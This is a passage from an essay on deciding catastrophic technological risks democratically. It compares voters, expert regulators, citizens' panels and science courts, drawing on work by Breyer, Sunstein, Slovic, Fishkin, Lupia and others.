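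The theory assumes that voters care mainly about themselves. The philosopher Toby Ord, quoted in *A new argument for estimating the probability that your vote will be decisive* (2024), shows that in a single national vote whose result is not a foregone conclusion, the chance of being decisive cannot be much lower than 1 divided by the number of voters. Most referendums fit that description. Suppose that in a country of 10 million voters the right choice is worth $1,000 to each of them, and that ten hours of study would raise one voter's chance of choosing correctly from 50 to 60 per cent. The study is then worth a thousandth of a cent to the voter herself but about $100 to the whole country, because the right choice benefits all 10 million people. With lives at stake the figure would be far higher, so a public-spirited voter has good reason to study a catastrophic danger. The review of *Against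 Democracy* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews criticises Brennan for not considering how strong such public spirit might be.

Another critic accepts that voters are ignorant but denies that they chose to be. Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013) argues that there is no evidence that many voters know the odds of their vote deciding the outcome, and people who don't know those odds can hardly be responding to them. They may think they already know enough. If so, raising the stakes would not make them study harder.

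Brennan concedes that people whose decisions count have a reason to learn the facts, but also a reason to use their power for their own benefit.

### Breyer on regulating the wrong dangers

Stephen Breyer, who became a US Supreme Court justice in 1994, thought that public fear had made American safety regulation wasteful. Zubler's 1994 review of his book *Breaking the Vicious Circle* recounts some of his examples. At a toxic waste site in New Hampshire, an extra $9.3 million of cleanup meant that children could safely eat the dirt on 245 days a year instead of 70. The site was a swamp, and no children were eating dirt there. A rule on fire protection in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. If lives could continue to be saved at the cabin rule's cost, $4.2 billion would save 42,000 people.

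Breyer blamed a vicious circle in which publicity frightens people about a small danger and Congress responds with a strict law. The science is uncertain, so the agency applying the law has to rely on assumptions that look arbitrary. The public then trusts the agency less and demands still stricter laws. He doubted that better public information would help, because most people struggle to think clearly about what he called an "inhuman type of problem".

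Breyer proposed a small group of civil servants who had each worked in several agencies and could move money and attention from minor dangers to serious ones. The group would be insulated from day-to-day politics. He hoped it would earn trust by doing its job well, as he thought the American military had.

Comparing cost per life saved requires a reasonable estimate of how many people will die, and nobody has a reliable one for an engineered pandemic, so Breyer's group could not rank that danger as it ranked waste dumps. It could still notice that the government spent billions on dumps and almost nothing on pandemics. Voters alarmed by a local dump are unlikely to notice this.

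### Sunstein on fear

In *The Laws of Fear*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2001) supports Breyer's plan on psychological grounds. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the public's worries with those of its own experts. Radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's top five health concerns, but the experts did not rank either. The experts put radon, a natural radioactive gas that collects in houses, near the top, while the public put it near the bottom.

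Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, traces much of this disagreement to the mistake of focusing on how bad a frightening outcome would be and almost forgetting to ask how likely it is. In one experiment, people said how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20. The median answer was $1 when the chance was 1 per cent and $18 when it was 99 per cent. Others, asked about a painful but harmless electric shock, gave median answers of $7 and $10 for the same chances. In another study, people thought nuclear waste much more threatening than radon even when the stated risk was identical. The outrage that nuclear waste provoked had almost as much effect on how threatening people found it as a 4,000-fold difference in risk.

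Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Making the risk ten times larger raised the average answer by 173 per cent when the description was plain, but by only 81 per cent when it was gruesome. The difference was in the direction he expected but was not statistically significant.

The psychologist Paul Slovic interprets the same kind of evidence more favourably to the public. He thinks ordinary people have a "rival rationality", because they care whether a risk is voluntary, whether they can control it and whether it falls fairly. Sunstein accepts that these concerns are legitimate but thinks factual mistakes explain most of the gap between public and expert judgments of risk. He wants governments to respond "to people's values, not to their errors", with experts in charge of regulation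 and elected politicians able to overrule them.

Much of Sunstein's evidence comes from cases where somebody can state the probability. He accepts that if nobody can, it may be sensible to focus on the worst case. An official who puts the risk of a new kind of pathogen research at 1 in 100,000 may be guessing, and a voter who ignores that number is not necessarily wrong to do so.

Probability neglect can also make people too calm. When researchers described the chance of dying on a single car trip as 0.00000025, 90 per cent of respondents said they would not wear a seat belt. A person can reasonably ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, but if 200 million people face it, about 400 will die. Expert bodies may therefore be most useful for dangers that the public has never pictured and does not fear.

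### Speed, secrecy and detail

Speed is one argument for expert bodies that would apply even if voters were well informed. Swine flu appeared in March 2009 and had spread between continents by April, according to Cairns in *The WHO and the 'Whose Values?' Problem*. No country could have organised a referendum in that time, and even the assembly of the World Health Organization's member states meets only once a year. This is a reason to let officials act during an emergency, but voters could still decide beforehand what emergency powers officials should have and when those powers should lapse.

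Secrecy is a harder problem. A committee with security clearance can read a method for making a virus spread more easily and check whether the laboratory's precautions are adequate, but giving voters the method so they could do the same would also reveal it to people who might use it. Voters could still decide whether that type of research should go ahead, because that requires knowing what might go wrong but not how to cause it. The committee's secrecy also prevents outside scientists from finding its mistakes.

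Safety rules change often as engineers discover cracks, suppliers replace parts and researchers publish new results. A regulator can amend a licence in weeks, but a text approved by voters is often hard to change. California's 2020 initiative on app-based drivers, for example, required a seven-eighths majority of the legislature for most amendments. A similar requirement would be dangerous if voters had approved a reactor safety standard that turned out to be wrong.

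A yes-or-no ballot also leaves out the conditions that many people care about. Suppose that 30 per cent of voters want to restart a nuclear plant now, 30 per cent want to close it for good and 40 per cent want to restart it once the evacuation roads are wider. If the first two groups rank the conditional restart second, it would beat either alternative by 70 to 30. But on a yes-or-no ballot, 70 per cent vote to restart the plant, and the government claims a mandate to do so immediately, which 70 per cent oppose. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, has said that a single vote cannot settle nuclear safety. An expert body can attach conditions to its approval and check that the operator has met them. A ballot with three options would be fairer, but somebody would still have to choose the options.

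### Guarding against expert error

Expert bodies make mistakes, some of them disastrous, so the case for them depends on how well their rules catch errors. Fixed terms and a secure budget make it harder for a minister to punish members for an unwelcome finding. Conflict-of-interest rules require members to declare their shares, grants and consulting work, and to stand aside from decisions that could enrich them.

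Publishing the reasoning probably catches more mistakes than either of those rules. If a regulator publishes its data, its assumptions and the views of dissenting members along with its conclusion, people don't have to take the conclusion on trust, and a hostile engineer can use the material to try to prove it wrong. A second group of specialists can then review the work before anyone acts on it. They are most useful if they were trained elsewhere, since people who learned the same methods tend to miss the same things.

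Courts offer a further check. Sunstein describes how the US Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the federal workplace safety agency had to show a "significant" risk before it could regulate a toxic substance. In 1991 an appeals court struck down an Environmental Protection Agency rule banning asbestos because its costs were out of proportion to its benefits. Sunstein sees such rulings as a defence against probability neglect, but they can also leave a real danger in place. The agency did not complete another asbestos ban until 2024.

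### How much evidence is enough

Under Sunstein's division of labour, experts settle questions of fact and the public settles questions of value. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot separate the two. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and that decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner pointed out that people rightly demand more proof that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

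Take a regulator deciding whether to approve an engineered bacterium. If she bans it and it is harmless, she has raised a false alarm, with a cost *F*. If she approves it and it is dangerous, she has missed a danger, with a cost *M*. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous. The expected cost of a ban is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of approval is *p* × *M*. A ban is therefore the better choice when

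*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

A regulator who thinks a missed danger is four times as bad as a false alarm should ban the bacterium when *p* is above 20 per cent. One who thinks it is 99 times as bad should ban it when *p* is above 1 per cent. If the tests put *p* at 5 per cent, the first regulator approves the bacterium and the second bans it, although they agree on all the evidence.

One reply is that a scientist should report a probability, say 5 per cent, and let a minister decide. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey defended this reply in 1956, but Rudner had anticipated it. A scientist who reports 5 per cent must already have judged that the evidence supports that figure well enough, rather than 3 or 10 per cent.

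Heather Douglas revived the argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. In one of her examples, pathologists studying the chemical dioxin had to decide whether ambiguous changes in rats' livers counted as tumours. Counting them made a false alarm more likely, and leaving them out made a missed danger more likely. The estimate a minister receives depends on many such choices, which she may not know about.

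Douglas allows values an indirect role in setting how much evidence scientists require, but not a direct role as reasons to accept a claim. Because a reactor accident would kill thousands, an engineer may demand stronger proof that the reactor is safe, but she may not treat the country's need for electricity as a reason to conclude that it is.

### Who should set the standard

Elected politicians could decide how to weigh different errors before the experts look at the evidence. A parliament might require regulators to treat a missed danger as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, or forbid any reactor whose estimated chance of a meltdown exceeds a stated figure. Specialists would then apply a standard that voters could change at the next election. This works for the final decision, but no parliament could write a rule for every judgment experts make while interpreting the evidence, such as how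 to classify an ambiguous rat liver.

Philosophers have recently tried to work out which of these choices need public control. Andrew Schroeder argues that scientists should follow the values most common among the public, which he thinks they could often learn from existing data. This is inexpensive, but it can ignore minorities. Zeynep Pamuk proposes a "science court" in which a jury of citizens questions opposing experts. Hannah Hilligardt argues that scientists need not follow public opinion at each step if they are carrying out a task that a democratic institution properly gave them.

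Cairns suggests democratic control over the definitions that experts apply, but not over each application. Similarly, the legislature defines slander, and a jury decides whether the evidence proves it. The jurors have to judge how much proof is enough, but nobody thinks they should consult an opinion poll. They may not, however, rewrite the law to get the verdict they want.

In Cairns's view, the World Health Organization did something similar with swine flu. In 2003 it described an influenza pandemic as involving "enormous numbers of deaths and illnesses". In May 2009 it dropped those words, and in June it declared a pandemic. The director-general made that decision in private, advised by a committee of 15 experts she had selected. The declaration prompted governments around the world to activate their emergency plans, but the disease turned out to be mild in most cases. The Council of Europe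 accused the organisation of changing the definition of a pandemic, and the organisation replied that it had changed only a description.

Declaring early may have been reasonable, since nobody yet knew how deadly the virus was and a missed catastrophe would have been much worse than an expensive false alarm. Cairns objects to changing the general standard to settle one case. If governments had agreed on the definition publicly beforehand, the experts could have judged the evidence in private and still been under democratic control.

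This answer is persuasive when the category already exists. It helps less with a new technology, because the people who write the definition may not know what to worry about. If the definition is loose, the choice also goes back to the experts. Cairns notes that American disability law is loose on purpose, so that officials can deal fairly with unusual cases. He also doubts that the World Health Organization's assembly would be fully democratic, since weak states may not dare to defy powerful ones.

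### Capture, narrow membership and accountability

An industry captures a regulator when the regulator begins to serve the industry instead of the public. Critics of the swine flu declaration suspected that drug companies had influenced it, and Japan's parliamentary inquiry blamed the Fukushima accident partly on collusion between TEPCO and its regulators. Capture can happen without bribery. Sunstein cites findings of "affiliation bias", in which specialists' views of a risk vary with who employs them.

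Defenders of expert bodies reply that companies also lobby parliaments and pay for referendum campaigns, and that it is easier to check the finances of 15 commissioners than those of a whole legislature. Breyer's plan to move civil servants between agencies might also help, because someone who expects to leave nuclear regulation for food safety has less reason to please a utility. Conflicts of interest are hardest to avoid with a new technology. If most people who understand it work for the companies developing it, a strict conflict-of-interest rule may leave the committee without enough expertise. One compromise is to let company scientists give evidence but not vote.

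Experts can also be too similar to one another. Sundaram asks whether the molecular biologists who dominated the Asilomar conference were trying to head off stricter regulation by outsiders. Estlund worries that any group selected for its knowledge may share a hidden bias that outweighs the knowledge. Slovic's surveys give this some support. White men in the United States worried less about most hazards than other people did, but about 30 per cent of them accounted for the difference. This group rated almost every risk as very low and tended to be richer, better educated and more conservative. Sunstein points out that the surveys do not show whether these men had misjudged the probabilities or just felt more secure. Either way, a committee of such men would probably approve things that a more varied one would question. Governments can choose more varied specialists without giving up expertise.

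Lack of accountability was the main complaint at Breyer's 1994 confirmation hearings, where Senator Joe Biden called his approach "presumptuous and elitist". Biden said Americans knew that coal dust killed more people than nuclear reactions did but still feared reactors more. He thought they were entitled to that preference and that experts should not treat it as a mistake.

Breyer had answered in his book that "Representative democracy is not undemocratic". He argued that one group with published criteria would replace thousands of scattered decisions with a few clear policies, so Congress and the public could see who was responsible and object. Politicians may still be reluctant to create such a group. *Reforming Risk Regulation*, an article from the Brookings Institution, finds that most proposals of this sort conflict with democratic responsiveness, the principle that elected officials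 care about most when they design agencies. According to the article, the only plausible way to make risk policy more coherent is to give agencies more resources and so more control over which dangers the government takes up.

Sunstein's condition that politicians must be able to overrule the experts is also less reassuring when the danger is irreversible, because Congress can repeal a bad rule on waste dumps but cannot recall an organism that has already spread. For such technologies, parliament would need time to read an expert body's reasons and reject its approval before that approval took effect.

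## The case for citizens' panels and for dividing the question

A parliament that can reject an expert body's approval has to judge that approval, but its members may have no more time than voters to study a reactor or a pathogen laboratory. Supporters of citizens' panels want to give a small group of ordinary residents time to study such projects, as South Korea and South Australia have done on nuclear questions. Many of them would also divide the question, so that experts estimate the risk and informed citizens judge whether it is acceptable.

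### A formula for acceptable risk

Suppose a technology brings a benefit *B* when it goes well and a loss *C* when it fails, and that it fails with probability *p*. Its expected value is (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *C*. This is positive, and the technology is worth having, only when

*p* < *B* / (*B* + *C*)

If *C* is 999 times *B*, the limit is 0.001. People who think one failure would cancel out 999 successes should therefore allow the technology only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 1,000.

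Under the formula, specialists estimate *p*, and the public decides how bad *C* is compared with *B*, which no experiment can settle. For example, a committee of the US National Research Council wrote in *Understanding Risk* (1996) that no amount of analysis can show whether a 30 per cent lifetime risk of cancer for one person is better or worse than a 15 per cent risk for each of two people. The expected number of cancers is the same, so the choice depends on what people think is fair. Dividing the question this way also means the public does not have to deal with the tiny probabilities that Sunstein's subjects handled so badly.

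The public still needs facts to do its job. To compare *B* with *C*, a panel has to know how many people an accident might kill, how long the land would stay empty and what would replace the electricity. It also has to know what period the limit covers, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of failure each year adds up to about 4 per cent over 40 years. If panel members regard human extinction as an unlimited loss, the limit falls to zero, and they have to reject any technology with even the slightest chance of causing it, including one that makes some other catastrophe less likely.

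### Why choose the public by lot

An opinion poll could supply the ratio of *C* to *B* and would cost less than a panel, but the political scientist James Fishkin, in *Can Deliberation Cure the Ills of Democracy?*, argues that governments should follow what people think after they have considered a question properly. He developed the deliberative poll, which organisers around the world have used about 150 times. His four criteria for a government that reflects the will of the people are equal inclusion, a meaningful choice, deliberation that has consequences, and an effect on policy (Salon, 2025). A referendum does well on inclusion but can do badly on deliberation, and an expert commission has the opposite problem.

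Most voters have little reason to study a question that their vote will not decide, and the people who attend public meetings tend to have strong and untypical views. A panel chosen by lottery helps with both problems, because it includes people who would never have volunteered and puts them in small groups where each voice counts. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin et al., 2025) reports on a 2021 study in which 962 Americans discussed climate and energy policy, while a control group of 661 only filled in the questionnaires. The participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. This suggests that ordinary polls are a poor guide to considered opinion, although a changed opinion is not necessarily a better one.

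How well a panel represents the public depends on its size. If 55 per cent of the public would reject a technology after hearing the evidence, a perfectly random panel of 25 people would still have a majority in favour of it about 31 per cent of the time. With 101 people this falls to about 16 per cent, and with 961 to about 0.1 per cent. Real panels are less random, because people can decline the invitation. Organisers can correct for age and education, but interest in politics is harder to correct for.

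In *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, Hélène Landemore (2012) makes the bolder claim that a group chosen by lot can find better answers than a group chosen for its ability. She imagines three members of the French parliament choosing a city to test a new programme in. Each suggestion prompts another member to think of a better city, until the first speaker names the best one, a city in his own district that he had overlooked. Landemore prefers a lottery to an election because a lottery reproduces the variety of the population.

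Landemore calls her argument "purely a priori", and it relies on Hong and Page's disputed theorem about diversity and ability. In her example, everyone recognises the better city as soon as somebody names it. Panel members with different values may not agree on which option is better. If that disagreement ends their discussion early, the result depends more on each member's ability, which favours experts. *Cognitive Diversity, Binary Decisions, and Epistemic Democracy* proves that a choice between only two options can never satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Landemore's argument therefore does not support a panel that may only approve or refuse a reactor, though it may support one that can look for better conditions.

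*The epistemic value of deliberative democracy* drops the assumption that people recognise the best answer when they hear it. In its model, selection by lottery still makes better use of diversity than elections or rule by the knowledgeable, but diversity alone is not enough to establish that democratic deliberation beats every undemocratic alternative. Fishkin's argument is a safer basis for letting panels judge acceptability, because a panel only has to show what the public would think and doesn't have to be cleverer than anyone else.

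Even if both arguments are right, a panel can still be manipulated. Lobbyists cannot know in advance who will be on it, but they can try to influence whoever writes the briefing papers and picks the witnesses.

### When experts disagree about the probability

Dividing the question works only if experts can estimate *p* precisely enough to compare it with the limit. Suppose a panel sets the limit at 1 in 1,000, and one group of experts puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000 while another puts it at 1 in 200. The ordinary average of the two estimates is about 1 in 400, which is above the limit. The geometric mean, the square root of their product, is about 1 in 1,400, which is below it. Both are reasonable ways to combine estimates, so a technician who picks one may make the decision without the panel noticing.

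More research does not always narrow the gap. In 1994 the US Environmental Protection Agency completed a $6 million reassessment of dioxin that drew on about $1 billion worth of studies. If cancer risk rises in proportion to the dose, one form of dioxin is among the most carcinogenic chemicals known, but under a different assumption the same data imply it could be much less dangerous. The 2,000-page reassessment did not settle which assumption was right.

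A panel could decide how cautious to be when experts disagree. It might, for example, approve a technology only if even the most pessimistic credible estimate is below the limit. Somebody would still have to decide which estimates are credible.

### Kantrowitz's science court

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz wanted a court to settle such disputes. Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, traces the idea to his 1967 article. Scientists on opposing sides would present their evidence and cross-examine each other before a panel of judges, who would be scientists from neighbouring fields. The judges would publish a list of the facts that both sides accepted, their findings on the disputed ones, and the points on which nobody had enough evidence. They would not recommend policy, so in terms of the formula they would announce *p* and leave *B* and *C* to others.

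A White House task force under Kantrowitz recommended a trial in 1976, and both presidential candidates that year supported the general idea. Interest faded after Jimmy Carter took office, and no full-scale trial took place.

The nearest attempt was in Minnesota, where two utilities planned a 172-mile high-voltage power line across farmland. According to Physics Today's *DOE uses science-court concept; Minnesota does not* (1978), the governor proposed a science court on the line's effects on health and safety. The farmers wanted the court to consider whether the line was needed and where it should go, with the governor as judge. He refused, and the court never met. The physicist Barry Casper and the political scientist Paul Wellstone interviewed protesting farmers and concluded that they mainly objected to losing land without their consent for a purpose they doubted, so even an accurate finding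 about health would not have answered their objection.

The US Department of Energy had more success in 1977, when it used a similar procedure to compare eleven designs for fusion reactors. The official in charge was generally pleased, and said that critics sometimes came to support a design when its advocates produced convincing evidence. Kantrowitz thought the procedure worked because the department had the power to impose it, a power the governor lacked. It probably also helped that everyone involved wanted a working reactor and disagreed mainly about how to build one.

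Casper argued that choosing which questions go to the court is already a political act. Other critics feared that an official verdict would silence dissenting scientists, or doubted that anyone who understood a dispute well enough to judge it could be neutral. Cranor (1993), in *Science Courts, Evidentiary Procedures and Mixed Science-Policy Decisions*, applied the first objection to chemicals that may cause cancer. To say how dangerous a low dose is to humans, judges must decide how to weigh conflicting studies and how strong the evidence must be, which raises the problem of inductive risk. Without such judgments, they might agree on little more than how many laboratory animals had developed tumours.

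Kantrowitz (1995), in *The Separation of Facts and Values*, replied that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He suspected that politicians who called the separation doubtful did not want it. He was right that an imperfect separation can be useful, since cross-examination may expose a scientist who presents a preference as a finding. But the Minnesota court failed because the two sides could not agree on what to ask it, which better cross-examination would not have fixed. Zeynep Pamuk has revived the science court with a jury of citizens. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), she rejects Kantrowitz's strict division between a factual stage and a later discussion of values.

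### Alternating analysis and deliberation

The National Research Council's committee agreed with the critics that the public should be involved before experts finish their work. It summarised its model as "Deliberation frames analysis and analysis informs deliberation". Officials, experts and the people affected first discuss what the decision is about and which harms matter. The experts then analyse those harms, the group discusses the results, and the experts may do more analysis if new questions arise.

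A negotiation over drinking water in 1992 and 1993 shows why the order matters. Chlorine kills microbes in water but also creates by-products that can cause cancer, and the Environmental Protection Agency had treated the problem as a trade-off between the two dangers. Some of the negotiators asked whether suppliers could instead remove the natural substances that react with chlorine. Scientists found that this would help but would not be enough. The group also discovered that nobody knew enough about the quality of untreated water. It therefore proposed a provisional limit on by-products and measures to prevent them, required large suppliers to collect the missing data, and planned to reconsider the limit a few years later. If the agency had asked a panel only how to balance microbes against cancer, the panel would have weighed the wrong options.

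The timing of an analysis can be controversial. In East Liverpool, Ohio, people living near a hazardous waste incinerator noticed that the definitive study of its risks would come only after test burns. They feared that by then the owners would have spent so much that the government could not refuse permission, whatever the study found. The same could happen with a reactor or any other technology that is expensive to build and cheap to run.

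The committee also described a model by Ortwin Renn and colleagues that keeps some division of labour. As the National Academies' *Integrating Analysis and Deliberation* explains, organised interest groups lead first, then technical experts, and finally a group of citizens chosen by lot. This lets non-experts influence the question before the experts answer it. But the committee thought too few places had tried the model to recommend it with confidence.

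The committee also acknowledged that there was little systematic knowledge about which forms of participation worked, and that its proposed process could cost more, take longer and help anyone who gained from delay. It therefore recommended the most extensive version for only a few important disputes. A later review of environmental decisions, in the National Academies' *Practice*, found that success was more likely when the people affected helped to formulate the problem.

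Politicians can still reject the result of a well-designed process. When California's environmental agency set out to rank environmental risks, it first put technical and non-technical members on separate committees. After some participants complained that the scientists might overlook whether risks were distributed fairly, the agency redesigned the project and the scientists paid more attention to fairness. The governor then distanced himself from the findings.

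### What to ask a panel, and when

Alternating between experts and citizens takes months, which is too long for an emergency. Under a proposal for governing AI published in 2026, citizens' assemblies would therefore meet before and after an emergency, but not during one. Beforehand, an assembly would say what society values and how much risk it will accept, and set limits on what officials may do in a crisis. Afterwards, it would review whether officials had kept to those limits and acted legitimately. Specialists alone would diagnose technical incidents, because the work is urgent, requires knowledge that citizens seldom have, and may involve information that is dangerous to share.

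The proposal gives citizens the tasks where delay does the least harm, and it would give officials less excuse to invent powers for themselves during a crisis. The later review is harder to keep separate from diagnosis. If officials shut down a system because they thought it was about to cause a disaster, an assembly can hardly judge their conduct without asking whether the evidence supported them. Its members would need an independent expert to explain that evidence, and some of it might still be secret. An assembly also cannot set sensible limits for a kind of emergency nobody has imagined.

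### Lafont's objection

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont asks why people outside a panel should accept its conclusions. Suppose that 60 per cent of the public opposes a nuclear waste store. A panel of a hundred people starts with the same opinions, but after three weekends of evidence 70 per cent of its members support the store. As the members learn more, their views become less like those of the people they represent. If the government follows the panel, most people have to accept a decision they disagree with. Lafont argues that they would have to defer blindly, because they did not elect the panel and did not hear what persuaded its members.

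Fishkin and colleagues reply that the panel's conclusions represent what the whole public would think under good conditions. This may be true, but a person who still opposes the store cannot check it. Fishkin and colleagues also suggest publicising the panel's reasons, but concede that simply being exposed to other people's deliberations may have little effect on a polarised issue.

Their most ambitious answer is to let everybody deliberate. The groups of about ten in the 2021 experiment met by video with an automated moderator, which limited each turn to 45 seconds and prompted people who had not spoken. Participants rated this moderator at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human ones. Software like this could make mass deliberation much cheaper, but people would still need a reason to spend a weekend on it.

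### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

Combining a panel with a referendum avoids blind deference more simply, because the panel informs the voters, who then decide. Oregon has done this since 2010. In its Citizens' Initiative Review, about two dozen voters, chosen to represent the state's electorate, spend five days studying one ballot measure and hearing from both sides. They then write a statement, which the state prints in the official pamphlet it sends to every registered voter. According to the Democracy Fund, an American foundation, the statement gives arguments for and against the measure but does not endorse or reject it.

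In *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens’ Initiative Review*, Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues studied the review's first year. In an online experiment, reading a statement affected what voters knew about the measure, how they weighed competing values and how they intended to vote. A telephone survey also linked use of the statement to voting choices, but its results were mixed. The survey is weaker evidence because people who choose to read the statement may differ from those who do not.

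In 2012 the researchers ran another online experiment, asking four groups of voters ten factual questions about Measure 85, a proposal on corporate tax refunds. They concluded that ordinary citizens can give other voters accurate and useful information about complex policies. Gastil (2014) argues in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues* that readers use what they learn to make up their own minds instead of just following a cue. If so, the review largely answers Lafont's objection, at least for the people who read the statement. Nearly half of Oregon's voters knew about the reviews in autumn 2012, so more than half voted without that help.

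The reviews have depended on private money, according to the Scholars Strategy Network, an organisation of academics. This would be awkward in a vote on a dangerous technology, since the companies developing it might be the most willing donors. Massachusetts tried a review in 2016, and its legislature later considered a bill to pay for future ones from the state budget. People in focus groups there wanted more detail about how the review worked before they would trust it.

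Oregon's panels also cannot change the text of a measure. A panel could warn voters that a measure lacked an important condition, but it could add that condition only if it met before the wording was final.

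## How well voters and experts judge rare, severe dangers

Even after reading a panel's statement, voters need a fair idea of how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be. The panel and the specialists who advise it need this too. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared the judgments of ordinary people and specialists with each other and, where accidents have happened, with the accident record.

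### Two meanings of risk

In the late 1970s, Slovic and his fellow psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked four groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by the risk of dying that each posed to society as a whole. Three of the groups were lay people: 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), 30 college students and 25 members of a business club. The fourth group was 15 people who assessed risks professionally, including an economist, a biochemist and a government regulator of hazardous materials. Slovic (1987) set the rankings side by side, with 1 as the riskiest. Five of the 30 items show the pattern:

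| | League | Students | Business club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Surgery | 10 | 11 | 9 | 5 |
| Non-nuclear electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |

The experts' ranking closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while the lay rankings followed it only loosely. The League members and students estimated that nuclear power killed the fewest people of anything on the list in an average year, so the looser match did not come from a belief that reactors killed many Americans. For a disastrous year, they raised their estimate about a hundredfold, and more than a quarter of them expected at least 100,000 deaths.

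The researchers also had people score each item on nine characteristics, such as whether those exposed had chosen the danger and whether they could control it. Nuclear power scored at or near the worst end on all of them. A larger study covered 90 hazards and 18 characteristics. Many of these scores rose and fell together, so the researchers used a statistical method called factor analysis to combine them into two underlying factors that explained most of the pattern. A hazard scores high on "dread" if people see it as uncontrollable, deadly, potentially catastrophic and unfair in whom it harms. It scores high on unfamiliarity if they see it as new, invisible, slow to take effect and poorly understood by scientists. The more dread a hazard inspired, the riskier lay people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. The experts' rankings were only weakly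 related to either factor.

The public may have been wrong. The question was about dying, and motor vehicles killed about 50,000 Americans a year while nuclear power killed almost none. The same researchers found that people overestimate deaths from dramatic causes, such as tornadoes and homicide, and underestimate deaths from diabetes and strokes. Sunstein's work on probability neglect also supports this view.

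The answers also fit Slovic's view that the public has a "rival rationality". Someone can give nuclear power both the lowest death toll and the highest risk without miscounting the dead, because they may be thinking of later generations or of how bad the worst year might be.

Later events partly support each side. Chernobyl killed about 30 people within months in 1986, and estimates of the eventual cancer deaths range from about 4,000 to several tens of thousands. The respondents who expected 100,000 deaths in a bad year were therefore too pessimistic, at least so far. But ranking dangers by deaths would miss most of the harm at Fukushima, where people mainly lost their homes and land. People also have good reason to doubt a low risk estimate for an unfamiliar technology, since there has been little time to see how it fails.

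The groups were small, and none was a random sample of the public or of experts. The business club and the League disagreed sharply about nuclear power, so speaking of a single lay view is misleading.

### Copying people who know more

A voter might not have to judge a danger herself if she can follow someone who has already judged it. In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival insurance reform initiatives. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, the political scientist Arthur Lupia (1994) surveyed voters to test what they knew about the measures and whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each.

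Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed ones, differing by less than 3 percentage points on every measure. Among those who did not know it, the gap reached 49 points on Proposition 103, which the consumer campaigner Ralph Nader supported. The Los Angeles Times' *Head-On Voter Collision Totals Special Interests* reported that Proposition 103 passed even though the campaign against it cost more than $60 million.

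Lupia's knowledge test could count a blank as a correct answer, and someone guessing at random had almost an even chance of being classed as well informed. Stricter scoring of the same answers gives gaps of 3 to 8 points for poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position and 11 to 36 points for those who did not. Knowing the industry's position still helped, but less than Lupia thought.

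Lupia and his colleague Mathew McCubbins later worked out when such cues should help. In the model described in *The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia 2004), a speaker who may be lying tells a voter which of two options is better. She follows the advice only if she thinks the speaker probably shares her interests and may know something she doesn't. She can count on choosing well only if she is right about him. A penalty for lying, or a good chance that somebody will check what he says, can make up for a lack of shared interests. Lupia and McCubbins tested this by having people predict coin tosses, at a dollar for each correct prediction, after hearing from an adviser who sometimes gained when they were wrong.

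These conditions were easy to meet in 1988, because voters knew that insurers understood insurance and wanted to protect their profits. They are harder to meet with a new technology. If a company warns that its own product is dangerous, voters may not know whether it is worried about them or wants rules that keep out competitors. Independent specialists may also disagree, which leaves voters who trust them equally no better informed. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991) shows that without credible cues, rational voters can end up choosing the outcome they like least, which gives well-funded groups a chance to manipulate them.

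Nuclear specialists campaigned on both sides of California's 1976 initiative to restrict nuclear power, and three nuclear engineers resigned from General Electric and campaigned for it. Hensler and Hensler (1981), in *Science policy by referendum*, found that most of the Californians surveyed knew very little about nuclear plants, and that how much people knew was almost unrelated to what they thought of nuclear power. Teaching voters more facts might therefore have changed few votes.

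Cues, such as an interest group's position, may not help voters even when they know them. *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, by Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins, reports on interviews with 1,002 voters leaving polling stations in San Diego in November 2008. Proposition 7 on that ballot would have made California's utilities produce half their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. Its opponents, led by the utilities, spent almost $30 million. About 26 per cent of the voters went against the preference on renewable energy that they had stated minutes earlier. Those who knew the utilities' position, or basic facts about the measure, were no more likely to vote in line with their preference than those who knew neither.

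Most of the mismatched votes came from supporters of renewable energy, 36 per cent of whom voted no. Only about 13 per cent of opponents voted yes. Some supporters may have had good reasons to think the measure was badly written. Burnett and colleagues suggest that many people vote no as a defence when a proposal is complicated. If so, cautious voters would tend to stop a dangerous technology if the ballot asked them to approve it, but let it go ahead if the ballot asked them to ban it.

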